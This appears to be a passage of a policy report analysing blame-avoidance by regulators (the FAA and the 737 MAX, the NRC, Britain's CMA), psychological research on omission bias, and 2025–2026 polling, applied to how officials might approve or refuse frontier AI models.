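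The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. Under this system, some Boeing employees check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA would need many more staff to do all the checking itself. But the employees who do the checking depend on Boeing for their pay and promotion. Boeing surveyed them in November 2016, and 39% of those who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", while 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020).

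The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the FAA's own report on pilot training. It certified the MAX on March 8, 2017.

Boeing knew what remained on the certification schedule and what each week of delay would cost, while passengers knew almost nothing about it. Boeing could complain to a reviewer's managers or to members of Congress, and the industry could offer an FAA official his next job. Ali Bahrami, a senior FAA manager, left in 2013 for the trade association that represents Boeing and other aerospace companies, then returned in July 2017 as the FAA's head of safety. He had no part in certifying the MAX, but his career shows that an official may later work for the industry waiting for his decisions.

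The FAA might have approved the aircraft even without pressure, because Boeing had not told it everything it knew. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he considered the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to recognise and react to that kind of failure within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared the result with the agency.

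A survey of the FAA's own staff provides better evidence of pressure. In late 2019, 56% of employees in the aircraft certification service said outside influence on the agency was excessive and was affecting safety. According to the survey report, senior leaders' handling of industry pressure was "at the heart" of the agency's problems with safety culture. However, the staff answered after two crashes, when it was natural to think badly of their managers, and the survey didn't cover who had decided what about MCAS.

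### The forecast after the first crash

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX triggered the MCAS software soon after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Eight days later the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond when the aircraft's controls push the nose down automatically. The FAA had deleted a reference to MCAS from an early draft of the directive.

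In December, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never fixed the software, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet, which they expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) quotes Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, as saying that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer.

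The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which the agency expected by July 2019. The decision is easier to defend than the forecast of 15 crashes makes it look, because the forecast covered decades and the officials were deciding about the next seven months. The committee's report gives the fleet's life as 30 years. If 15.4 crashes (the exact estimate) are spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft for 30 years, one crash is expected about every 9,400 aircraft-years. Roughly 300 aircraft flying for seven months add up to 175 aircraft-years, which puts the chance of another crash before the fix at about 2%. With the 45-year life that Marco News reported, the chance is a little over 1%.

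An official who cared only about blame would easily have chosen to wait. Grounding the MAX would have infuriated Boeing and its customers that day, while waiting carried about a 98% chance that nothing would happen and nobody outside the agency would ask about the forecast. An official who cared only about passengers might have grounded the aircraft, since 2% is a very high risk in modern aviation, or might have decided that the directive to pilots was enough for a few months.

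The 2% figure was probably too low. The FAA's staff assumed that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond correctly to a mistaken MCAS activation, although even a Boeing test pilot had been too slow. If ten in a hundred had failed, the chance of a crash before July would have been between 12% and 19%. Blame avoidance could have discouraged officials from questioning a convenient assumption, or they could have trusted pilots too much. Bahrami told the committee's investigators that pilots were "part of the system".

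It is still unclear who knew about the forecast. The staff presented it to a review board in Seattle, but Bahrami said he wasn't familiar with its details, and the FAA would not tell the committee which senior officials had seen it. When a National Academies of Sciences panel later reviewed the FAA's method of assessing risk, the agency declined to discuss this assessment, The Columbian reported. Either senior officials never saw the forecast, which would mean the FAA had a serious communication problem, or they saw it and had a strong reason not to say so, because they could no longer claim that nobody had foreseen another crash.

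In February 2019, Bahrami briefed DeFazio and a colleague in Congress. According to their report, he and other FAA officials mostly blamed the Lion Air pilots and called the crash a "one-off". Between the crash and March, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft.

### The second crash and the late grounding

On March 10, 2019, the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The next day the FAA told other countries that it had no data to justify action. By March 12, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and Singapore, among others, had grounded the aircraft. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said his agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding".

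On the morning of March 13, Boeing staff showed Bahrami that the two aircraft had followed similar paths. They also told him about a part from the crash site that showed the wing flaps had been up, a condition for MCAS to activate. Bahrami said he then walked into Elwell's office and told him to ground the fleet. The FAA did so at 3 p.m.

Most of the regulators that acted first had no more evidence than the FAA, but they answered to different audiences. A French or German official who grounded the MAX hurt the main competitor of Airbus, which builds many of its aircraft in those two countries. China acted first and, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*, did not let the MAX fly again until 2023. National rivalry may explain those decisions, but Australia and Singapore also grounded the MAX, and they had no airliner manufacturer to protect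 and little to lose if the aircraft turned out to be safe.

The FAA also had a reason to hesitate apart from Boeing's sales. Grounding the aircraft would mean admitting a mistake, as it does when a drug regulator withdraws a product it had approved. Fear of harming industry would have led to delay too, so the events of those three days can't show how much each motive mattered. The FAA says that it acts on data and waited until it had enough. But it was asking for proof that the aircraft was unsafe, when after two crashes in five months it could have asked Boeing to prove that the aircraft was safe.

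Foreign regulators' groundings of the MAX also raised the FAA's risk of blame. By the evening of March 12, the agency stood out among the world's major regulators for refusing to ground the plane, and another crash in the United States would have been easy to trace to that refusal. The MAX remained grounded in the United States for about 20 months, until November 2020.

### Who took the blame

The House committee's investigation lasted 18 months, and its Democratic staff wrote the final report. They blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, its managers for hiding information and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". They also accused the agency of regulatory capture, which means serving the companies it is supposed to control. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure among the main causes the inquiry found.

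Most of the officials who had to answer for the approval had not given it. Michael Huerta, who led the FAA when it certified the MAX in March 2017, left when his term ended in January 2018, before either crash. His eventual successor, Stephen Dickson, had been in the job for four months when he testified about the MAX in December 2019. Bahrami returned to the FAA after the certification and was responsible for safety between the crashes, but he was still in his post when the committee reported, and he retired the following year. Boeing, by contrast, fired its chief executive in December 2019.

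FAA officials could also defend themselves by pointing to the rules. In a February 2019 draft review of MCAS, the agency found no violation of its regulations, and Boeing also concluded that it had complied. The committee thought this made matters worse, because it meant an aircraft could satisfy every rule and still be unsafe.

Air crashes are among the easiest harms to trace to a product, because investigators recover flight recorders and wreckage and usually find out what failed. Tracing the 737 MAX crashes to a particular official's decision was much harder. An official could point to the test result Boeing had withheld, the Boeing employees who had done the checking, the airline's maintenance or the pilots. Delegation therefore lowered an official's expected penalty for a wrongful approval, even in an industry where everyone notices the harm. The FAA itself was less protected. European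 and Canadian regulators, which had usually presented a united front with it in public, demanded their own changes before they would let the MAX return.

### How long an accident changes a regulator

The FAA had grounded another Boeing aircraft earlier in the decade before it grounded the MAX. In 2013 it grounded the 787 after battery fires that killed nobody. A National Transportation Safety Board investigation completed in November 2014 found inadequate testing, lax FAA oversight and flawed technical assumptions. The House committee saw "striking parallels" with the MAX, which the FAA certified a little over two years after that investigation ended. The embarrassment over the 787 either changed the agency too little or came too late to affect a project already well advanced.

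The 346 deaths had a much longer effect. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual new MAX aircraft. Shepardson (2026) reported that Boeing would get this power back for all MAX and 787 aircraft only in July 2026 (*FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). The agency was also slow to approve new versions of the MAX. When it certified the small MAX 7 on August 3, 2026, the FAA (2026) wrote that it had spent "almost a decade" on the review and had carried out or directly reviewed significant work in areas such as flight controls. That sounds like an answer to the charge that it had let Boeing check itself. The largest version, the MAX 10, had to wait until October (OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026)).

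In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Four bolts that should have held it were missing. Nobody died, but the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, a cap that Shepardson and Catchpole called unprecedented. Airlines pay most of the price on delivery, so the cap cost Boeing sales when it was already losing money.

Fear of blame would explain why an accident without deaths led to such an expensive restriction. After the earlier crashes, no FAA official could plausibly claim to have been surprised by a serious failure at Boeing, so a third disaster would have been much more damaging for officials. But the missing bolts were direct evidence that Boeing's factories were making dangerous mistakes, and a limit on production gave the company time to correct them, so a regulator with no concern for its reputation might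 have imposed the same cap.

The FAA raised Boeing's production limit to 42 aircraft a month in October 2025, after 21 months, and accepted a further rise to 47 in May 2026. Both times, it said its inspectors had reviewed the production lines thoroughly, as Yamat and Funk (2025) and AviationPros reported. Boeing needed the increases to pay its debts and catch up with Airbus, and The Spokesman-Review noted that orders for its aircraft had become prominent in the Trump administration's trade agreements. The FAA was therefore under pressure to relax the limit, but it may also have done so because Boeing's work had improved. Evidence that inspectors had turned down an increase Boeing wanted would help show that their reviews could have ended in refusal.

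Some of the FAA's extra caution toward Boeing therefore lasted about seven years. That figure probably overstates the effect of the two crashes, because the door plug blowout revived public anger just as it might have been fading. The FAA changed its behaviour only after the second crash. After the first, officials could still treat the accident as a foreign airline's mistake.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

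Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, have mostly accused it of being too slow. The president nominates the NRC's five commissioners for fixed terms and the Senate confirms them, an arrangement meant to keep reactor safety at some distance from politics.

Congress tried to speed up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with the ADVANCE Act of 2024. Among other changes, the law required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include the aim of not unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy. A company waiting for a licence can quote that statement when it complains, though the statement doesn't determine whether a particular reactor is safe.

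Trump went further on May 23, 2025, when he signed an order that criticised the commission for approving so few commercial reactors in recent decades and told it to write new rules. The rules were to include an 18-month deadline for a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor. An application isn't automatically approved if the NRC misses the deadline, but the order called for limits on the hourly fees the agency can charge applicants, so a long review could cost it money. The deadline also made delay much easier to notice, as the deadlines for drug reviews did.

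Three weeks later, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the commission under President Biden and whose term ran until 2029. The two-line dismissal email, which NOTUS published, gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman told NPR, "All organizations are more effective when leaders are rowing in the same direction" (*President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025)). Hanson said Trump had dismissed him "without cause". He was the first commissioner fired since the NRC began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

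There is little evidence that Trump fired Hanson for delaying reactors. The White House did not name a reactor that Hanson had held up, and he couldn't have set the pace alone because he was one of five commissioners and no longer the chair. Trump was also firing the leaders of other independent agencies, including Democrats on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which has nothing to do with licensing reactors. Hanson may have lost his job mainly because Biden had promoted him. Trump nominated another commissioner, David Wright, for a further term at about the same time (Morgan Lewis' *Leadership at the NRC* (2025)).

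The dismissal could still influence licensing if the remaining commissioners believed that delay might get them fired. Behr (2025) wrote in *White House fires NRC commissioner* that it had fuelled speculation about a stronger White House role in the safety regulation of new reactors, which Trump considers essential for powering AI. Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety expert at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said that it undermined the commission's independence (Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Fires Nuclear Regulatory Commissioner, Undermining Public Safety* (2025)). The headline of TMIA's *Trump’s NRC firing raises alarms at pro-nuclear and watchdog groups alike* suggests that some pro-nuclear groups were worried too. These groups had a practical reason to worry, because a licence reassures neighbours and investors less if they suspect that the regulator was afraid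 to refuse it.

A commissioner in 2025 therefore had the most reason to worry about the White House's opinion. The White House could see which applications were pending and how long each had taken, and it had shown that it could fire a commissioner by email. People living near a proposed reactor had much more to lose from a wrongful approval, but they would probably discover the mistake only after an accident, and they could not remove a commissioner.

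The decisions since then don't show how much this mattered. When Trump fired Hanson, the NRC was considering advanced reactors in Tennessee, Texas and Wyoming and the reopening of the Palisades plant in Michigan. In July 2025 it cleared Palisades to return to operation, but the plant's owner had started applying in 2023, so most of the review took place before the order and the dismissal. Faster approvals of new designs wouldn't settle the question either, because the ADVANCE Act and better-prepared applications could have the same effect. To find out whether fear changed the results, a researcher would have to examine the reviews themselves, for example by checking whether staff asked fewer safety questions after June 2025 and whether commissioners overruled staff more often.

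The history of nuclear power also makes it hard to say how long an accident keeps a regulator cautious. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to stricter rules, and American utilities ordered hardly any new reactors for decades afterwards. But they had been cancelling orders for several years before the accident because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. With so few orders, the regulator had few new applications to approve or refuse.

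### The Competition and Markets Authority

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can block a merger that would substantially reduce competition, or approve it on conditions. If it wrongly lets two phone companies merge, customers may pay a little more each month for years and few will know why, whereas the companies know what a refusal would cost them. Blame-avoidance theory predicts that officials in this position will be too permissive.

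For a while the CMA seemed to contradict that prediction. In 2023 it blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, angering both companies, then accepted a revised deal. An angry company can complain and appeal to a tribunal, but it can't dismiss the officials who refused it. Such companies became a much greater threat to the CMA once ministers took their side.

The Labour government elected in July 2024 had promised economic growth above all. On Christmas Eve, Prime Minister Keir Starmer and two senior ministers wrote to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and other regulators, telling them to remove barriers to growth (Classic FM's *Chair of UK's competition regulator removed by government* (2025)). The CMA replied on January 13, 2025 that it was "fully supportive" of the government's focus on growth, according to the law firm Willkie. Eight days later,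 the government removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, and appointed Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's business in Britain, as interim chair.

The government formally called this a resignation, but BBC's *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair* reported that ministers had pushed Bokkerink out because they were not convinced the CMA was focused enough on growth. Government sources said ministers wanted to send a signal while two of them were trying to attract investors at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The finance minister, Rachel Reeves, said there that Bokkerink had a "different strategic approach" (Alliance News' *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor* (2025)). Retail Week reported that Bokkerink warned against competition authorities becoming "vulnerable to short-term expediency or vested interests".

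Bokkerink's removal is better evidence than Hanson's dismissal that a government will punish a regulator for holding industry back, because ministers came close to saying openly that they objected to how the agency was doing its job. But Bokkerink had not personally decided the mergers that companies complained about. Groups drawn from an independent panel decide the CMA's in-depth merger cases, to keep those decisions away from the board and from politicians. Ministers removed Bokkerink and left the panel's members in place. An official may therefore have to fear blame for refusals that she did not make, and a structure designed to protect decision-makers may not protect their boss.

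The CMA was becoming more accommodating before ministers removed its chair. It had approved the merger of the mobile networks Vodafone and Three in December 2024 after a long investigation. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, it had also offered to consider more flexible conditions for mergers in its response to the government's plans for industry. These steps came too early to be effects of the removal. They may have been reactions to earlier pressure from the government, or the CMA may have come to think that some of its critics were right.

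Afterwards, the government issued formal guidance that described growth as its "overriding national priority", and the CMA promised to become faster and more predictable. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. The CMA had been looking at the partnership since 2023, and it gave the legal reason that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. Both facts count against any suspicion that the decision was connected with the arrival of a chair from another large technology company. According to Macfarlanes, when the government made Gurr's appointment permanent, the approval came with reservations about him and concern about the CMA's approach to enforcement. By then critics were also accusing the CMA of leniency.

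The number of mergers the CMA blocks each year would not show whether it has become more lenient. If companies believe it has, they will propose mergers they would previously have thought hopeless, and the CMA could block as many as before while applying a weaker standard. A fairer test would compare similar mergers from before and after January 2025, but this is difficult because there are few large ones. Competition lawyers quoted in The Global Legal Post's *CMA's problems 'greater than one man'* doubted that replacing the chair would do much for the economy.

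### The speed of punishment

Superiors can punish a regulator for delay much faster than the public can punish one for a wrongful approval. Hanson lost his post three weeks after Trump's order on nuclear licensing, and Bokkerink lost his post four weeks after the ministers' letter. The first MAX crash came almost 20 months after the FAA certified the plane, and the House committee published its final report three and a half years after certification. An official who expects to stay two or three years may sensibly worry more about the White House than about an inquiry that her successor will face.

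The gap might be smaller for frontier models. A developer can release a new model to millions of people in a day, and an attacker can start using it immediately, so some of the harm could appear while the approver is still in office.

Fixed terms are the usual way to protect an official from a superior who wants quick approvals, but Hanson was dismissed with four years left in his. A month earlier, the Supreme Court had given the president broad freedom to remove most appointees at independent agencies without cause. An American AI agency with a similar structure might therefore protect its leaders less than its founding law appeared to. CAISI, which lost two directors in 2026, gives its leaders even less protection.

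## What the public blames officials for

A president can dismiss an official within weeks, but voters can punish her only through politicians, who may act on the public's anger or ignore it. If voters blame officials more for harm than for delay, politicians who need their votes have a reason to punish an official who approves a dangerous model. Psychologists have found that people often judge harm more severely when someone caused it by acting than by failing to act, and most Americans polled in 2026 said they wanted more caution with AI. But this evidence is indirect, because there appears to be no published experiment on whom people would blame for wrongly approving or refusing an AI model.

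### Omission bias

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from action more harshly than equal harm from inaction. The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied it in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). They asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 of every 10,000 young children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. Participants said how high the risk from the vaccine could be before they would refuse it for their own child.

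Someone who only wanted the child to live would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000. Many participants set a lower limit, and theirs averaged about 5. If the vaccine killed 7 in 10,000, then among a million children, 700 would die with it and 1,000 without it. A person with a limit of 5 would refuse it, accepting 300 extra deaths to avoid causing any. Participants were also reluctant when they imagined being policymakers deciding for many children, which is close to a regulator's job. Some explained that they would be responsible for deaths from the vaccine but less responsible, or not responsible at all, for deaths from the flu.

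Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003) questioned this result. They ran vaccination experiments with differently worded questions, found little sign of omission bias, and suspected that the original questions had exaggerated it. Baron and Ritov replied in 2004 with experiments in which the bias appeared again on average, although some people preferred to act.

The evidence is better for judgments of other people, which matter more here because the public is judging the official's decision. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated an experiment about a tennis player who knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. In one version he recommends the dressing, and in another he keeps quiet while the opponent orders it. The 313 participants judged the recommendation more immoral than the silence, by a little under half a standard deviation. With a gap of that size, a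 random person who read about the recommendation would judge the player more harshly than a random person who read about the silence roughly 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) combined 21 samples from earlier studies and found an average effect of the same size, 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for people's own decisions. Some of their tests suggested that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones, so the true effect may be smaller.

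Omission bias is therefore probably real but moderate. A participant who would accept at most 5 deaths from a vaccine to prevent 10 from the flu is giving each vaccine death the weight of two flu deaths. In the first example calculated earlier, harm was 18 times as traceable as lost benefit and carried ten times the penalty. Omission bias could explain only a small part of that gap. The participants also knew both death tolls, whereas the public rarely learns how many people a refusal hurt.

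### Which decision counts as acting

Under premarket approval, a model stays off the market until an official approves it. She has to act to approve it but can delay it by doing nothing. Omission bias would then make people judge a mistaken approval more harshly than a delay that does as much harm.

Under the June 2 order on frontier models, by contrast, the developer can release its model once the review period ends, so officials let a model through by doing nothing and have to act to stop it. The Commerce Department's June 12 letter to Anthropic was plainly an act, and it was clear who had caused the loss. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the government denied having given permission. The same psychological bias that favours refusal at a drug regulator could therefore favour release at an AI agency with the opposite default.

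Ritov and Baron's *Status-Quo and Omission Biases* (1992) used stories in which something would change unless a person acted to prevent it. Participants reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that followed from acting than from not acting, even though acting kept things as they were, so they weren't simply favoring the status quo. If people think the same way about AI, an official who blocks a model that would otherwise have come out gets little protection from having preserved the status quo.

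However, an official who does nothing has less protection from blame than an ordinary bystander. Haidt and Baron (1996) found that people distinguish less between acts and omissions when someone's role makes them responsible for the outcome. Most of us would blame a lifeguard who watched a swimmer drown nearly as much as one whose bad directions led to the drowning. If a law names an official whose job is to object to dangerous models, people may treat her silence as a decision. They are much less likely to do so under a voluntary framework in which nobody has a duty to object.

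A written warning would probably also weaken the official's protection from blame. Once an evaluator tells her that a model can help attackers, letting the deadline pass looks like a choice. She could reduce the risk of blame by recording why she decided not to intervene, but then she would have signed something very like an approval.

### Drug decisions in the laboratory

*Accountability Amplifies the Status Quo Effect When Change Creates Victims* (1994), by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger, reports the closest experiment. Participants acted as regulators and decided whether to allow American sales of a drug that would help some patients and harm others. Some were told the drug was already on sale, and others that it was not. Participants tolerated more risk from a drug already on sale, and the difference grew when they expected to have to justify their decision. Those who would have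 to answer for letting a new drug in were also more inclined to delay the decision or pass it to someone else.

The participants behaved as blame-avoidance theory predicts an approver will, even though they had no careers at stake. But the experiment measured only how people acted when they expected to be judged, not how harshly an audience would have judged them for each error.

A fairly simple experiment could test how people assign blame for decisions about frontier models. Every participant would read about an official who has the same test results for a model. In some versions she allows its release and an attack using it kills 20 people. In others she blocks it and 20 patients die without a treatment the model would have helped to find. The researchers would also vary whether the model needed her approval or would be released unless she blocked it, then ask how much she was to blame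 and whether she should keep her job. Half the participants who read that she blocked the model would not be told about the 20 patients. Responses from the other half would show whether people blame an official for a lost benefit they know about, and comparing the two groups would show how much her protection from blame depends on people not knowing.

### Accepting or deflecting blame afterwards

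Miller and Reeves found that executives who accept blame do better than those who deflect it, both in invented scenarios and in real crises. Executives generally do better still when there is no crisis. Accepting blame would help a president more than an approver. After an attack that used a model his administration had reviewed, a president could accept responsibility on television, look like a leader and dismiss the official who had approved the model.

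The experiments also don't show that the White House made a mistake in July when it said that release decisions rested entirely with the companies. Miller and Reeves compared leaders whom people had already connected with a crisis. If the public never connects the government with a model's release, no one will ask the president to accept responsibility for it.

### Safety against speed and China

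Most Americans say they put AI safety ahead of speed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on interviews with 1,202 adults on September 24–27, found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. According to an Arabic-language news report on the poll, El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 81% put safety ahead of staying in the lead on innovation, although 69% thought it important to keep competing with China.

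In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters on December 12–15, 2025, respondents chose between developing AI carefully to manage risks to the United States and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. About eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten chose speed, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose speed, but majorities of both parties preferred the careful approach.

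The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, 2026. Swartz (2026) reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority wanted stricter rules even if that might give China the lead. More Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it. But in the firm's 2025 survey, most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. People who hold both views could be angry with an official for approving an unsafe model or for letting China get ahead by delaying a safe one.

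The poll question closest to premarket approval dates from January 2025, when the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,228 people to choose among approaches to advanced AI. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported that 73% chose mandatory safety measures together with approval by a government board before release, while 7% chose to regulate users but not developers. The most popular option combined two policies, so the poll doesn't show how many people would have chosen an approval board alone.

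Other polls in 2026 asked about the pace of AI. Hendrix (2026) collected five of them in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. The Economist and YouGov asked, "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked a similar question, while CBS News and YouGov asked what American AI companies should do about the speed of development. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of likely voters, asked, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" and offered safety or innovation as answers.

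| Poll | Date and sample | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Jan. 19–21, 2025; 1,228 people | Safety mandates and prior approval | 73% | 74% | 74% | |
| *Trump and AI* | Sept. 15–16, 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Safety rather than innovation | 76% | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| CBS News/YouGov | Sept. 16–18, 2026; 2,051 adults | Slow down or stop | 55% | 68% | 41% | 58% |
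| AP-NORC | Sept. 24–28, 2026; 2,140 adults | Developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% | |
| Economist/YouGov | Oct. 2–5, 2026; 1,381 registered voters | Advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% | 74% |

Republicans' answers depend heavily on the question. Nearly three quarters prefer safety to innovation, but in the CBS poll, only 41% said companies should slow down or stop. An official who refuses a model is slowing a company down, so the CBS result may be the better guide to how Republican voters would react to a refusal. An official in a Republican administration has more reason to care about that 41% than about the national majority.

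CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China, yet more than half want American companies to slow down or stop. Both wishes could be met only if China slowed down too, which an American official can't bring about by refusing to approve a model.

The lead over China seems to matter to voters, though less than safety does. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a Pew survey that summer, 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Americans were three times as likely to say China was ahead as to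 say the United States was, though many were unsure, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Fairly few Americans therefore seem likely to see a delay as the loss of a lead.

### The 2026 exit poll

AI appeared to matter to voters in the November midterms. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), puts the share who called them a "crucial or major factor" at 56%.

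The question does not measure views on approving models, because it joined AI to data centres, the buildings that house the computers running it, and many voters were thinking about the buildings. Big majorities opposed having one in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them. Someone who votes against a data centre because it uses a lot of water and electricity may not care whether an official tested the model that runs inside it. Voters on either side could also call the issue a major factor, and a voter can have several major factors. In a separate survey of about 80,000 voters, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

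Politicians may still act as if the exit poll measured those views. Lau and colleagues wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI, and Democrats who will run congressional committees from January have promised investigations. An official who expects a committee to summon her has reason to worry about a wrongful approval, even if those voters were mostly angry about electricity bills. But the investigations promised as of late 2026 covered AI companies, data centres and the White House's ties to industry, so an official who had approved a model was not an obvious target.

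### Audiences that care more about winning

President Trump opposes a slowdown because he wants to stay ahead of China, and he told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the AP-NORC poll, two thirds of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. But among Republicans surveyed in *Trump and AI*, 40% approved, 18% disapproved and the rest weren't sure, so his party gave him little reason to change course. He can't run for a third term, and an official who works for him has more to fear from his disapproval than from the public's.

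Developers and investors follow particular decisions much more closely than most voters do. A voter who told Quinnipiac that safety comes first may never hear that an official refused to approve a model, so the official may get no credit for it.

Security officials want American companies and agencies to have the best models, but they also fear that China will steal or misuse them. That fear can make an approval look worse than a refusal, as it did in a dispute over computer chips in November 2026. Licensing records released by the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee showed that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending the chips concerned to China. Members of both parties still criticised the administration and pushed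 for stricter rules, according to Lau and colleagues.

Legislators sometimes attack officials for approving a product, even before anyone can point to harm. Licensing records made these export approvals easy to trace, but no similar record exists for the models that officials reviewed that summer. A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had also drawn attention to the exports. Critics might react the same way if an official approved a frontier model for Chinese customers, but they would have less reason to if she approved one for Americans.

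### From opinion to punishment

None of the polls asked whether people would blame an official for approving or refusing a particular model. People can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without giving anything up, and they might not defend an official who then blocks a model. Some of them might lose a tool they had planned to use at work, and others might read that a Chinese company has released something better.

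People also judge a decision differently once they know how it turned out. Baron and John Hershey (1988) asked participants to rate a surgeon's decision to perform an operation with an 8% death rate on a man with heart disease. Participants rated the decision higher when the man lived than when he died, although the surgeon had known the same facts in both versions. An official who approves a model with a 1% risk of serious harm could be judged the same way. If the model causes a disaster, voters who had been indifferent to its release, or even eager for it, may decide that she was reckless.

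Polls are more useful for predicting what voters will tolerate. An official who refuses a model can defend herself by citing the majorities who favour caution, and a politician who attacks her for slowing things down probably doesn't speak for most voters. This suggests that the general public's penalty for a wrongful refusal (BL in the earlier calculation) is fairly low. It was probably low before the summer's hacking incidents too, since 59% of registered voters told Fox News in January 2026 that the use of AI was moving too quickly.

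The polls provide much less evidence about the penalty for a wrongful approval. Voters who want caution might punish the official, the company that built the model or the president, or they might never learn that an official had reviewed the model.

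## Committees, secret votes and shared responsibility

Anyone who wants to punish an official for approving a dangerous model has to find out who approved it. That is harder when several people shared the decision, and harder still when they voted in secret. Governments have better reasons for setting up committees than shielding officials from blame, since a second reviewer may notice what the first one missed. But committee members may also worry less about making mistakes, because each is less likely to be blamed.

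### Agreement, collective responsibility, secrecy and anonymity

Suppose a panel of five decides whether companies may release frontier models, and the law requires three votes for approval. This rule affects which models the panel approves even if everyone knows how each member voted.

The panel might also take collective responsibility, which means every member defends the decision in public, including those who argued against it. Cabinets in parliamentary systems usually work this way. This makes what Weaver called "circling the wagons" a standing rule, which applies even if newspapers have reported who disagreed.

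When a committee votes in secret, the public knows who its members are and what they decided, but not how each member voted. This lets governments hide an abstention on the EU's committees. Reviewers can also be anonymous, as scientists who referee papers for journals usually are. An author can't pressure a referee whose name he doesn't know, but the journal's editor knows who the referees are and can stop using a careless one.

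A government can combine voting rules and disclosure rules as it likes. For example, it could require unanimity and publish every vote, or let a simple majority decide and publish none.

### How a voting rule trades one error for the other

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how a voting rule turns the mistakes of individuals into the mistakes of a committee. In their model, n people examine a project and each says yes or no. The project goes ahead if at least k of them say yes. Each person approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability, p₂. If p stands for either of these, the committee's chance of accepting the project is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

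C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways of choosing j people out of n.

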